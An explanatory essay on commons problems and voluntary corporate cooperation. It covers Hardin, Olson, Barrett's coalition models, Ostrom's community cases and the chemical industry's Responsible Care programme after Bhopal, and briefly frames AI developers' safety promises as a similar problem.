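# The tragedy of the commons and the limits of corporate cooperation, from environmental agreements to AI safety

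## What a commons problem is and why firms face one

A commons problem, or tragedy of the commons, arises when people who share something each do what is best for themselves and together ruin it or leave it in a worse state than any of them wants. The usual examples are pastures, fisheries and the air. Companies face such problems too. A factory that filters its waste pays for the filter, while everyone along the river, including its competitors, gets the cleaner water.

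Since the 1980s, companies have tried to deal with several problems of this kind by agreement, including chemical accidents, deforestation and ozone depletion. Since 2023, the companies that train the most capable AI models have made safety promises that raise the same difficulty, and in September 2026 they called for AI development to slow down. The theory for judging whether such promises can hold is much older and began with the example of cattle grazing on shared land.

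### From the pasture to the industry

William Forster Lloyd, an economist at Oxford, lectured in 1833 on the poor state of common grazing land in England. *Tragedy of the Commons*, a much later encyclopedia entry by the ecologist Garrett Hardin, quotes his question: "Why are the cattle on a common so puny and stunted?" Lloyd answered by comparing two fields. A man who adds a cow to his own full field gains nothing, because she eats grass his other cows would have eaten. On a common, the new cow eats grass that would have fed everybody's animals, so her owner bears only a small part of the loss. A prudent man eventually stops adding cattle in either field, but he stops later on the common. Economists now call what Lloyd noticed an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others and is missing from the actor's own accounts.

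The Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon (1954) applied the argument to fishing in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*. A good fishing ground can yield a surplus, a catch worth more than it costs to land. A single owner would stop sending out boats once another boat added less to the value of the catch than it cost to run. Where nobody owns the ground, boats keep arriving as long as the average boat covers its costs, so the surplus attracts more boats until it is gone. Gordon thought this explained why fishermen were not wealthy even though they worked the richest waters in the world.

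Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, points out that a fishery can become worth almost nothing even if the fish survive, because the fishers have spent its value on racing one another. Even two boats competing for the best spot can waste part of that value, so the same problem can arise in industries with only a few firms.

Karpoff also found an early description of the problem among companies, in a 1919 report on Alaska's salmon canneries by two fisheries biologists working for the US government. A canner who left fish in the stream to spawn, they wrote, would protect neither the public interest nor his own, because his competitors would "thankfully accept and place in cans" whatever he spared. The biologists expected canners to cooperate with conservation only if they could lease or own fishing rights that would lose value when the fish declined.

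Hardin (1968) named the problem in *Tragedy of the Commons*, which asks readers to picture a pasture open to all and a herdsman deciding whether to add one animal. The herdsman receives all the proceeds from the animal, a gain of nearly +1. The overgrazing amounts to −1 in total, but all the herdsmen share it, so he bears only a fraction. He adds the animal, and he and the others keep adding more for the same reason. Most of this was already in Lloyd, as Hardin acknowledged, but Hardin extended the argument to pollution. He treated it as the same problem in reverse, with people putting waste into the commons instead of taking food out. A polluter's share of the damage is smaller than the cost of cleaning up, so he doesn't clean up.

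Hardin also argued that appeals to conscience are a poor remedy. Someone asked to hold back "in the name of conscience" hears that others will condemn him if he refuses, and suspects that they will privately think him a simpleton if he agrees. People who heed the appeal are also at a disadvantage to those who ignore it. Hardin preferred what he called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", and gave mild examples such as taxes and parking meters. His main subject was population, and he wanted society to give up the freedom to have as many children as one likes, a view that few people who cite the pasture today share.

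Three years before Hardin's essay, the economist Mancur Olson published *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which dealt with groups in general. Olson argued that people or firms with a common interest will not necessarily act on it as a single person acts on his own, though social scientists had tended to assume they would. If members get the benefit of the group's effort whether or not they contribute, a self-interested member leaves the effort to the others. Olson allowed for exceptions when the group is quite small, or when something makes contributing worthwhile for each member separately, such as coercion or a reward that only contributors receive. Neither exception applied to Hardin's herdsmen. Group size has remained central to the theory.

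### Ten firms around a lake

A fishery is a common-pool resource, which means that it is hard to keep people out and that a fish one person catches is no longer there for others. Clean air is a public good, which means that everyone can enjoy it whether or not they paid, and one person's breathing leaves no less for others. People take too much of a common-pool resource and contribute too little to a public good. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years*, complain that "tragedy of the commons" has become a catchphrase for both problems. Their complaint is fair, but both problems involve much the same temptation to free ride, which means enjoying the benefit of others' restraint without restraining oneself. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also uses the example of clean air, where one person's polluting less makes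 too little difference for anyone to notice, including that person, which is why countries pass laws about pollution.

Suppose ten firms share a lake. Each draws water from it and releases waste into it. A firm can cut its pollution by installing a filter, which costs 10 a year (in millions of dollars, say). Each filter makes the water cleaner and saves every firm, including the one that installed it, 3 a year. If all ten firms install filters, each saves 30 and pays 10, a gain of 20. A firm that installs a filter alone saves 3 and pays 10, a loss of 7. If the other nine install filters and one firm doesn't, that firm saves 27 and pays nothing.

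| Other firms that cut | Gain to a firm that cuts | Gain to a firm that pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 9 | 20 | 27 |

In every row, polluting is better by 7, which is the cost of the filter minus the 3 that the firm gets back from it. Each firm therefore pollutes whatever it expects the others to do, and all ten end up with 0 when they could have had 20 each. This happens even if all ten managers understand the payoffs in the table. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

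Competition makes matters worse for the firm that acts alone. It ends the year at −7, while the slightly cleaner water leaves each of its nine rivals at +3. If they all sell the same product, the rivals can use that advantage of 10 to charge less or invest more. Hardin argues that those who pursue only their own interest gain an advantage over the "angels", and that some of the angels then see they are losing and start doing the same.

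An industry's restraint is a public good for the firms in it. When most chemical plants run more safely, the public trusts the industry more and legislators feel less pressure to act. Nobody can exclude a careless firm from these benefits, and its share takes nothing from the others. It therefore gains from safety measures that the careful firms paid for.

The example counts only what the firms themselves gain. Suppose each filter saved every firm 0.5 instead of 3. The ten firms together would gain 5 from a filter that costs 10, so they would not install it even if they cooperated perfectly, though the town that drinks from the lake might gain 100. Cooperation among firms can address only the part of a harm that falls on the firms themselves. Someone outside the industry has to give them a reason to address the rest.

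A rule with a penalty could do both jobs. If each polluter had to pay more than 7 a year, cutting would become the better choice in every row of the table. All ten firms should welcome such a rule, provided it binds them all, because it moves each of them from 0 to 20. A company that asks for a common rule (a limit that binds every competitor at once) while declining to observe the limit alone is therefore not being hypocritical, since both choices follow from the payoffs in the table. The table can't show, however, whether the company means what it says.

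If the ten firms write the rule themselves, they come up against competition law (antitrust law in the US), which prohibits agreements between rivals that restrict competition. There is good reason to be suspicious of such agreements. Firms that hold back output to keep prices high face the same kind of payoffs as the firms on the lake. The high price is a public good for the sellers, but each seller gains by quietly selling more, which also helps customers. A pact to filter waste can thus have the same structure as a pact to raise prices, but the two differ in who benefits when the firms comply.

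### How large an agreement can be

A voluntary agreement among firms, with no law or penalty behind it, is in much the same position as a treaty among countries, which no third party can enforce. The economist Scott Barrett studied such treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), looking for ones that would hold because of the parties' own interests. That requires a stable coalition, a group that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

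On the lake, the firms first decide separately whether to join. The members then decide together, as if they were one company, whether to cut pollution. The outsiders act in their own interest, so they pollute. With three members, each would save 9 and pay 10, so the group doesn't cut. With four, each saves 12 and pays 10, so members cut only if there are at least four.

A group of four is stable. If one member leaves, the other three stop cutting, and the leaver gets 0 instead of 2. A fifth firm doesn't want to join, because it gets 12 as an outsider and would get 5 as a member. A group of five is unstable for the same reason, since any member can leave and get 12 instead of 5, knowing that the other four will keep cutting.

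So the agreement ends up with four members who gain 2 each and six outsiders who gain 12 each. The total gain is 80, compared with 200 if every firm cut. Every firm would like the group of four to exist but would prefer not to be in it. The group may also never form. While no more than two firms have signed, one more signature changes nothing, so a firm loses nothing by waiting for the others.

Four is the smallest group for which cutting pays in this example, and a different cost or benefit would give a different number. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, used a prisoner's dilemma of this linear kind to prove Olson's conjecture that only a "small" number of parties can sustain full cooperation without an outside enforcer. What counts as "small" depends on the problem, and ranges from fewer than three countries to as many as 200. The published version, Barrett (1999),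 adds that a treaty can sustain full cooperation among some 200 countries only when the gains from cooperation are small. Changing the figures for the lake helps show why.

| Cost of a cut | Benefit to each firm | Firms in the stable group | Total gain | Total if all ten cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 80 | 200 |
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 100 | 500 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 50 | 250 |

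When a filter brings each firm only 1.1, members gain from cutting only if all ten take part. If any firm left, the agreement would collapse, so all ten stay and gain 1 each. When a filter brings each firm 6, two firms are enough to make cutting worthwhile, and the other eight don't have to cut. In the bottom row, halving the price of filters surprisingly lowers the total gain from 80 to 50. Fewer firms cut, because two members are now enough to make cutting worthwhile where it used to take four.

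These exact figures shouldn't be relied on much, because they assume identical firms, all-or-nothing cuts and no penalty for staying out. Trade sanctions, which countries used against outsiders in the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, are one such penalty. But the mechanism applies beyond these assumptions. A member stays as long as its departure would make the others stop cutting, and once a group is big enough to do without any one member, each has a reason to leave.

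### What changes when firms meet again

Real firms face this choice every year, so they can threaten to stop cooperating if others cheat. Suppose all ten agree to cut for as long as everyone cut the year before, and to stop for good after any breach. A firm that cheats gets 27 instead of 20 this year and 0 in every later year. If a firm values each year's money at *w* times the previous year's, endless cooperation is worth 20/(1 − *w*) to it, which is more than 27 if *w* is above 7/27, or about 0.26. At *w* = 0.9, a more typical value, cooperation is worth 200.

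On these numbers the commons problem nearly disappears. It comes back when one looks at what the threat takes for granted.

One assumption is that everybody sees the breach. Suppose a firm can switch off its filter at night and collect 27 a year until the others find out, which takes some years. A firm with *w* = 0.7 does worse by cheating than by cooperating if discovery takes three years, but better if it takes four. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon recalls that earlier theorists suggested international institutions help by making dealings regular, so that the future counts for more, and by supplying the information and monitoring that states need to know when to retaliate. An industry's inspectors and published reports do the same for firms.

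Whether a firm cooperates also depends on how much it could gain by breaking the agreement. The patient firm with *w* = 0.9 stays because it gets 200 from staying and 27 from breaking the agreement. If a single breach also brought it a prize worth more than 173, such as a lasting hold on the market, it would leave, and the threat of ending cooperation afterwards would not deter it. Repetition therefore helps sustain cooperation when firms face the same modest temptation every year, but does much less when a single breach can decide the contest.

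The most serious difficulty is that the threat becomes harder to believe as the group grows. If one of the ten firms stops cutting, the other nine must carry out the threat and stop too, which leaves them with 0. If they carried on without the cheat, they would have 17 each, so they have every reason to meet and agree to continue. A firm that foresees this can cheat without fear of punishment. In the group of four, the threat is believable because the three remaining firms would lose 1 each by continuing and would rather stop. With a hundred firms on the lake, the other ninety-nine would each give up 287 to punish one cheat.

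Game theorists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if it survives such second thoughts. Barrett built this requirement into a second model, in which the game repeats endlessly. As with the coalition model, he concluded that such treaties do little when many countries share the resource. According to a text from the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, the punishment has to be harsh enough that no country gains by cheating, and attractive enough to the punishers that they don't want to call it off. Both conditions can hold only up to a maximum number of countries, which depends on the costs and benefits of the cuts.

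Other theorists are less gloomy. A milder threat is easier to believe, and it may be enough. Suppose a breach sends the ten firms back to the agreement of four, and the firm that cheated expects to be one of the outsiders, which get 12 a year. That firm still does better by staying in the full agreement if *w* is above 0.47. *How to cooperate in the emissions game* proves that, under certain conditions, a proportionate response can make even full cooperation self-enforcing. The response grows with the shortfall, and full cooperation returns soon afterwards, so an honest mistake doesn't end the agreement. No player or group of players gains by departing from the strategy, and none can persuade the others to adopt a different one.

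That result weakens the claim that large voluntary agreements must fail, but it does not show that they form by themselves. The players have to settle on this strategy out of many possible ones, and they need to see who fell short and by how much. Firms that keep their emissions secret from each other therefore can't use it, even if their managers are patient.

### Open access is not the same as shared property

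Hardin's pasture had no rules, so anyone could bring animals, and nobody could turn a newcomer away or limit a neighbour's herd. The economists Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop (1975), in *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy*, objected that common property in law and in history had meant property belonging to a group of co-owners, who had equal rights of use and kept everyone else out. Where grass was short, European villages gave each user a quota for the season, such as one horse, two cows, ten hogs and six geese. The English called this stinting. According to Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop, Britain enclosed so much of its common land because wool had become profitable and the lords wanted the land, not because of overgrazing.

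Hardin came to accept much of this. In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), he wrote that the "weightiest mistake" of his original essay was leaving out the adjective "unmanaged". He and Lloyd had analysed only those commons where a "help yourself" attitude prevails. He now said that a managed commons may work or fail, but still held that an unmanaged one ends in ruin once demand outgrows supply.

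As Frischmann and colleagues observe, Hardin's story assumes that the herdsmen cannot talk to one another and find a way to cooperate. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying people who had done so. The ten firms on the lake are in the herdsmen's position only as long as they cannot watch one another, charge for pollution or keep others out.

For companies, keeping others out may be the hardest of these. Villagers know who belongs to their village, but most industries are open to anyone with enough capital, and successful cooperation makes entry more attractive. If all ten firms on the lake install filters, an eleventh firm can build a plant there without a filter and still gain 30 a year from the cleaner water.

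## How some communities have managed a commons without collapse

The people of Törbel, a village of about 600 in the Swiss Alps, have grazed their cattle on a shared mountain pasture for at least five centuries without ruining it. A 1517 rule barred citizens from sending more cows up in summer than they could feed through the winter, so the hay from a citizen's own land limited his use of the pasture. A local official fined those who sent too many and kept half of each fine. Cheating was hard to hide because the villagers counted the cows on arrival to work out each family's share of the summer's cheese. Outsiders who bought land in the village did not gain a right to the pasture.

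Ostrom (1990) used Törbel as one of her cases in answering Hardin in *Governing the Commons*. She accepted that his model predicts what happens when people act separately, don't talk to one another and can't change the rules. She objected to applying it to people who can talk, act together and change the rules, as policy advisers did when they concluded that only government control or private ownership could save a shared resource. She noted that some governments in developing countries had turned village-managed forests into open-access ones by taking them over, then employing too few foresters and paying them so little that bribery became common.

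### Sharing a river in Valencia

The farmers around Valencia, in eastern Spain, grow vegetables on land that would be too dry without irrigation. Most of their farms are smaller than a hectare and depend on canals from the Turia, a river that used to run very low in some years and flood in others. Eighty-four farmers on two of the canals met in a monastery in May 1435 to approve rules, some of them already customary, on who had a right to water, how they would share it in good and bad years, and what fines a rule-breaker would pay.

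Water rights belong to the land, and each irrigated farm gets a share in proportion to its size. When water is short, as it usually is, the farms along a canal take turns from top to bottom. A farmer may take as much as his crops need as long as he wastes none, but if he hasn't opened his gate when the water arrives, he has to wait for the next round. In a severe drought, the crops in greatest need come first, and officials increasingly decide how long each farmer may have the water.

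Because the farmers take turns drawing water, they do much of the monitoring without extra effort. A farmer waiting for water can see whether the man ahead of him is taking too long, and that man can see whether the waiting farmer starts early. The farmers on each canal also elect a chief officer, the syndic, who must farm land there himself and who employs guards to patrol the canal. The syndics of seven canals sit as a court every Thursday morning outside the cathedral. They hear disputes in public, without lawyers, and decide on the spot. A syndic does not judge disputes from his own canal.

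Records of fines survive from Castellón, an irrigation district with a similar system. Officials there imposed 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, about a third of them after a complaint by another farmer. The fines were a few pennies at most, although the rules allowed much more and a stolen turn in a dry season could save a whole crop. Ostrom estimated that the district's roughly 1,000 households had about 25,000 opportunities a year to steal water, compared with about 200 recorded thefts. Even if the guards missed three thefts for every one they caught, farmers took only about 3% of these opportunities.

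Ostrom argued that such small fines worked because a farmer keeps the rules as long as he believes that most of the others do. A fine stops the offender and also shows him that other people who try the same thing will probably get caught. A farmer also benefits from watching his neighbours, because he learns whether it still makes sense to keep the rules himself. Ostrom had never seen or read about a case in the field that relied on the threat that held the ten firms on the lake to their agreement, in which one breach ends cooperation for good. Real communities forgave an occasional lapse, especially in hard times, and punished repeat offenders more severely.

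### How a fishing village lost control

Mawelle, a village in southern Sri Lanka, had about 300 fishers, most of whom fished from the beach with nets half a mile long. The beach had room for only two nets at a time, so the fishers worked out a rota that gave every net its turn at the best spot at the best hour. They rarely quarrelled over the order, even though three men were murdered in the village during one researcher's two-year stay. With about 20 nets, the rota gave all the owners a fair and profitable income.

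However, a family could increase its share of the catch by joining a new net. Each net had eight shares, so with 20 nets a man with one share received 1/160 of the annual catch. If his two sons split that share, each got 1/320. If one son kept the share and the other took a share in a new net, each got 1/168, and every other family got slightly less. As the population grew, many families made this calculation. Around 1940, a new road and an ice factory raised the price of fresh fish, which made adding nets even more tempting. By 1945 there were 71 nets.

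The fishers understood what was happening and repeatedly asked the government to enforce a 1933 law limiting the number of nets. In 1946 an official agreed to cap the number at 77. That limit more or less held until 1964, when an entrepreneur who wanted more nets went to his member of parliament. The leader of another faction then got nets of his own by backing the opposition's candidate. Between them they added 24 nets to the existing 84. The other fishers tried to skip the new nets by restarting the rota early, which led to a brawl at sea, and police stayed in the village for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns. In 1971 the average net went out seven times.

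### Eight design principles and how they have held up

Ostrom identified eight features in her long-lived cases, which she called design principles. She described the list as speculative and did not claim that a community must have all eight.

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends, so that outsiders can't take what the members have saved.
2. The rules suit the place, and what people owe in work or money is related to what they take, so that the rules are practical and people think them fair.
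3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them, because they see first-hand when a rule doesn't work.
4. Those who keep watch are users themselves or answer to the users, who can dismiss a lazy guard.
5. A first offence usually brings a small penalty and repeated offences bring larger ones, which stops most people from offending again without making enemies of them.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply near home, because people will disagree about what even a simple rule means.
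7. The government accepts the users' right to make rules, since otherwise anyone who dislikes a rule can go over their heads.
8. In large systems, small groups run their own affairs within bigger ones, because farmers on a side channel have different problems from those of everyone who shares the main dam.

Mawelle had suitable rules, people who kept watch and graduated penalties, but it couldn't keep newcomers out and the government overrode it.

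Two decades later, *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) collected 91 studies relevant to the principles and coded 77 cases from them. On a scale from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), the studies averaged 3.73. The nine purely theoretical studies were less supportive than the empirical ones, averaging 2.33. For each principle, the review also compared communities that had managed their resource successfully with communities that had failed.

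| Principle | Successes that had it | Failures that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Benefits are in proportion to what people put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Penalties rise with the offence | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Government accepts the users' right to make rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
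| Small groups sit within larger ones | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Having monitors who answer to the users is what best distinguishes commons that succeeded from commons that failed. Government acceptance of self-rule is also common among those that failed, which suggests that it makes self-rule possible but does little to make it succeed.

These correlations come from cases that researchers had their own reasons to write up, and they don't show what caused what. Agrawal and Chhatre, whose work is in the review, found that community forests in the Indian Himalaya with a guard were in worse condition than those without one. They attributed this to villages hiring guards when a forest is already in trouble.

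Cox and colleagues kept five of the principles unchanged and split each of the other three in two. They separated clear boundaries around the users from clear boundaries around the resource, and rules that fit local conditions, including social ones, from a fair balance between what people put in and what they take out. They also separated monitoring the users from monitoring the resource, because a fishing community can catch everyone who breaks the rules and still not notice that the fish are disappearing.

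### Talk and punishment in the laboratory

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) describes a laboratory game in which groups of eight people repeatedly divided 25 tokens each between a safe investment and a common pool. The pool paid well when it held few tokens, but each token earned less as the group put more in. Players who could not talk to one another put in far too much and earned only about a fifth of the maximum the pool could yield.

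A single discussion raised the yield to about 55% of the maximum, and a discussion before every round raised it to nearly three-quarters, although nobody could enforce what the players promised. When players could pay to fine one another but couldn't talk, the yield rose to a little over a third of the maximum, but the fines and the cost of imposing them left the players with under a tenth, less than they had earned without fines. Groups that talked once and chose to adopt a system of fines did best, keeping about 90% even after paying for it. Unlike the players who never talked, they had an agreement for the fines to enforce.

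*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) found that people will often punish free riders at their own expense, which the previous section left in doubt. Players in groups of four each received 20 tokens a round. Each token given to a common project paid 0.4 to every member, so the giver lost 0.6 while the group gained 0.6, much like a firm that installs a filter on the lake. In groups that kept the same members, about half of the players gave nothing in the tenth and last round when they had no way to punish one another. When they could pay to reduce one another's earnings, about four in five gave everything in the last round. Players punished free riders heavily, especially those who fell furthest below the group's standard, even though they gained nothing material from doing so.

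Fehr and Gächter attribute this largely to anger at free riders. A company's managers may feel the same anger, but they have to explain to its owners why they spent money on punishing a rival. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people act for themselves than on behalf of a firm.

### What groups of companies usually lack

The farmers in Ostrom's successful cases expected their children and grandchildren to work the same land, so they had good reason to care about its future and their own reputations. Companies can sell a plant or leave a market, and their managers may have left before the damage shows. Some firms plan decades ahead, but an agreement needs most of its members to do so.

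Most industries, like Mawelle, can't keep newcomers out. Competitors also can't watch each other as easily as farmers beside a canal, because much of what matters happens inside factories and offices, and firms have commercial reasons to keep it private. They can hire inspectors, but the best-supported of the design principles may mislead here. A guard who answers to the fishers has good reason to protect the fish, because the fishers lose if the fish disappear. But an inspector who answers to the factories has good reason to overlook waste that harms only the people downstream. Ostrom deliberately left such cases out of her book, along with groups that could form a cartel and influence the market price. Her findings therefore apply much more to the harm firms do to one another than to the harm they do to everyone else.

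Penalties are another weak point. The Japanese villages that Ostrom described could demand a little cash and some sake for the patrol, then confiscate tools and horses, and in the worst cases banish the offender. A trade association often has few penalties between a private warning and expulsion, and an expelled firm can stay in business and free ride on the remaining members. Companies also cannot count on the government to accept their right to make rules, because competition law restricts some of the rules they might make.

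### Whether the lessons carry over to larger groups

A common objection is that these successes are small and local. Ostrom chose to study resources that lay within one country and had between 50 and 15,000 users. Several scholars in the 2010 review doubted that her principles would work on a larger scale. Cox and colleagues could not determine whether they would, because they had not analysed large systems, but they thought it plausible that some principles would carry over, such as sharing costs and benefits fairly and having ways to settle disputes.

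In *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003) conceded that although local arrangements had sustained resources for centuries where communities were stable and outside forces didn't interfere, they often fail when change is rapid. Favorable conditions were becoming rarer, they wrote, and problems such as climate change and cross-border pollution extend far beyond a single village. They proposed combining different kinds of institution in overlapping layers, having officials and scientists talk with the parties concerned, and leaving room for experiment. The proposal is reasonable, but the long history of places like Törbel doesn't test it.

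The case in Ostrom's book closest to an agreement among companies is in Los Angeles, where public and private water producers were pumping groundwater faster than rain replaced it, which risked drawing in seawater. In three of the basins under the Los Angeles area, the producers formed associations, negotiated limits on pumping and created public water districts. These arrangements were still working after 30 or 40 years. In the nearby Mojave Desert, a water agency tried to settle rights across a huge region at once, working mainly with the larger pumpers, and suspended its lawsuit in 1974 without having limited anyone's pumping. The producers in the successful basins wrote most of the terms themselves, but they did so during lawsuits, and a court could enforce what they agreed.

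## Responsible Care: the chemical industry's code after Bhopal

On 3 December 1984, a poisonous gas called methyl isocyanate leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. It killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people and injured many thousands more, in the deadliest industrial accident on record. The accident damaged the reputation of every chemical company, not just Union Carbide. American insurers grew reluctant to cover anything connected with chemicals, even operations that posed no hazard to the public. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls showed that only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. Dave Buzelli, a vice president of Dow Chemical, said Bhopal had taught the industry that even the company with the best record in the world would suffer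 from another company's accident.

### A reputation that rivals share

The management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called this a reputation commons. When outsiders can't judge each firm on its own record, one firm's carelessness hurts the reputations of all the others too.

Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, give examples of companies harmed by problems at other companies in their industry. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more stock market value than the company making the recall. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the founding chairman of the industry's new safety institute described each plant operator as a hostage of every other. Governments can also hold a whole industry responsible. US officials couldn't tell which firms had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so they charged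 all chemical producers a fee to clean them up.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a reputation differs from a fishery. Overfishing hurts fishers directly, whereas pollution hurts chemical firms mainly through what other people think of it. A trade association can therefore protect its members by changing what people think, whether or not it also reduces the pollution.

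### What members had to do

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989. The association's members, about 180 firms by the late 1990s, made most of the industry's output. Members had to adopt the programme, but membership was voluntary, and most smaller firms stayed out.

Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered relations with neighbours and emergency planning, pollution, plant safety, worker health, distribution, and the safe handling of products by suppliers and customers. They required firms to set up certain procedures but let them choose their own targets. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste and releases but did not specify amounts. King and Lenox observe that a firm could comply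 by phasing out a solvent or using less paper in its offices.

Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. At first only a consultant saw individual firms' results, according to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*. In 1996 the association's board gave members until the end of 1999 to put all the practices in place, and it began telling one of its committees which firms were behind. Board members and staff then contacted those firms and urged them to do more.

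The association's policy allowed it to expel firms that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade. Some firms reportedly resigned under pressure. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law partly explains this leniency, because it limits how far rivals may punish one another. A trade association also depends on dues, so it is reluctant to lose members.

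### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox could test the programme because American factories above a certain size have had to report their toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since 1987. They used the 1987 to 1996 reports from 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members tended to be large, so they owned about a third of the plants.

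The EPA's list includes both war gases and food colouring, so raw emissions would have been a poor basis for comparison. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by the size of spill that triggers an emergency report, giving more weight to those with lower thresholds. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit in each year and line of business. A plant's score was the difference between that estimate and its actual emissions, and a firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

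Firms were more likely to join Responsible Care if they were large, concentrated on chemicals, or had names that business students recognised. These firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But firms were also more likely to join if they polluted more than others of their size in the same line of business, or worked in a dirtier line of business.

From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years of data, but the average non-member's yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while the average member's barely changed. This may be because, as King and Lenox suggest, the programme drew critics' attention to the firms outside it.

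The evidence that members did worse is fairly weak. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others and so looked dirtier in 1990 than they were. King and Lenox were more confident that membership had not made firms improve faster.

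The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), which covered the research, reported that the paper company Georgia-Pacific, a member, still considered the programme effective. The company's spokeswoman could not give specifics about its compliance.

### Who joins, and what joining does

A programme suffers from adverse selection when it mainly attracts the participants its organisers least want. Health insurance is the usual example, since people who expect to fall ill have the most reason to buy it. Responsible Care also offered a kind of insurance. After an accident, a member could point to the codes as evidence that it had followed accepted practice, and critics would struggle to tell good members from bad ones.

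Suppose membership costs 3 a year in dues and paperwork. It saves a clean firm 2 in lawsuits and bad publicity, and a dirty firm 8. If nobody checks on members, the dirty firm joins and the clean one doesn't. Now suppose members must meet a standard that the clean firm already meets and the dirty firm would have to spend 6 to reach. Joining would cost the dirty firm 9 in total and save it 8, so it stays out. Once outsiders notice that only clean firms belong, membership may become worth more than 3 to a clean firm, which would then join.

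Without such a standard, member firms also have less reason to make an effort, because membership protects them from some of the consequences of polluting. Economists call this moral hazard, and it could explain how a programme meant to reduce pollution might increase it.

Adverse selection also makes the programme hard to evaluate, because comparing members with non-members mixes the effect of joining with the reasons for joining. If firms join because their pollution is difficult to reduce, members will improve slowly even if the programme helps them. The programme could also look effective when it does nothing, if firms join because they were about to clean up anyway.

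In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, the economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to isolate the effect of Responsible Care membership on a plant's pollution. They used the fact that a company usually joins as a whole, while each of its plants pollutes separately. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it already has to do some of the work. Its plant in Louisiana therefore becomes more likely to be in the programme, for a reason unrelated to Louisiana. Differences in membership that arise this way can show how membership itself affects a plant's pollution. For companies with only one plant, they used other predictors of membership, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

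The 2013 version covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with similar plants whose owners had not joined. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so membership offset between three and four years of those reductions.

That figure is less certain than it looks. In an earlier draft with 2,735 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found a 7–9% increase in air pollution per worker, and only in some versions of the analysis. The method also assumes that what a company such as Dow learns in New Jersey doesn't make it cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana. That seems doubtful for a well-run company, although Gamper-Rabindran and Finger did test the assumption statistically. But neither the draft nor the published version found that the programme reduced the average member's pollution, and King and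 Lenox had reached the same conclusion by a different method.

### What the programme did for share prices

Responsible Care looks more successful when judged by whether it protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King searched newspapers for accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000 and found 92 suitable ones that had injured or killed someone. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they measured how far the shares of other chemical firms fell below their expected value over the next five days.

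| Period | Typical loss to other firms in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Negligible |

The firms that had the accidents lost about 1% on average over the whole period. So in the years after Bhopal, an accident at a rival's plant could cost a firm about as much as one of its own.

Barnett and King found that the time since Bhopal did not explain the change, as it might have if memories of the disaster had simply faded. They also found that the losses shrank specifically when the accident happened at a member's plant. Their evidence for the earlier rise is weaker, since only about 4% of their observations date from before Bhopal.

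Members gained no more from this protection than non-members did. By containing the damage from its own accidents, each member provided a public good to the whole industry. King and Lenox thought the largest firms had reason to pay for it anyway. A company like DuPont owns so much of the industry, and suffers so much from the industry's bad reputation, that improving it can be worthwhile even if others free ride. This is one of the exceptions Olson allowed for.

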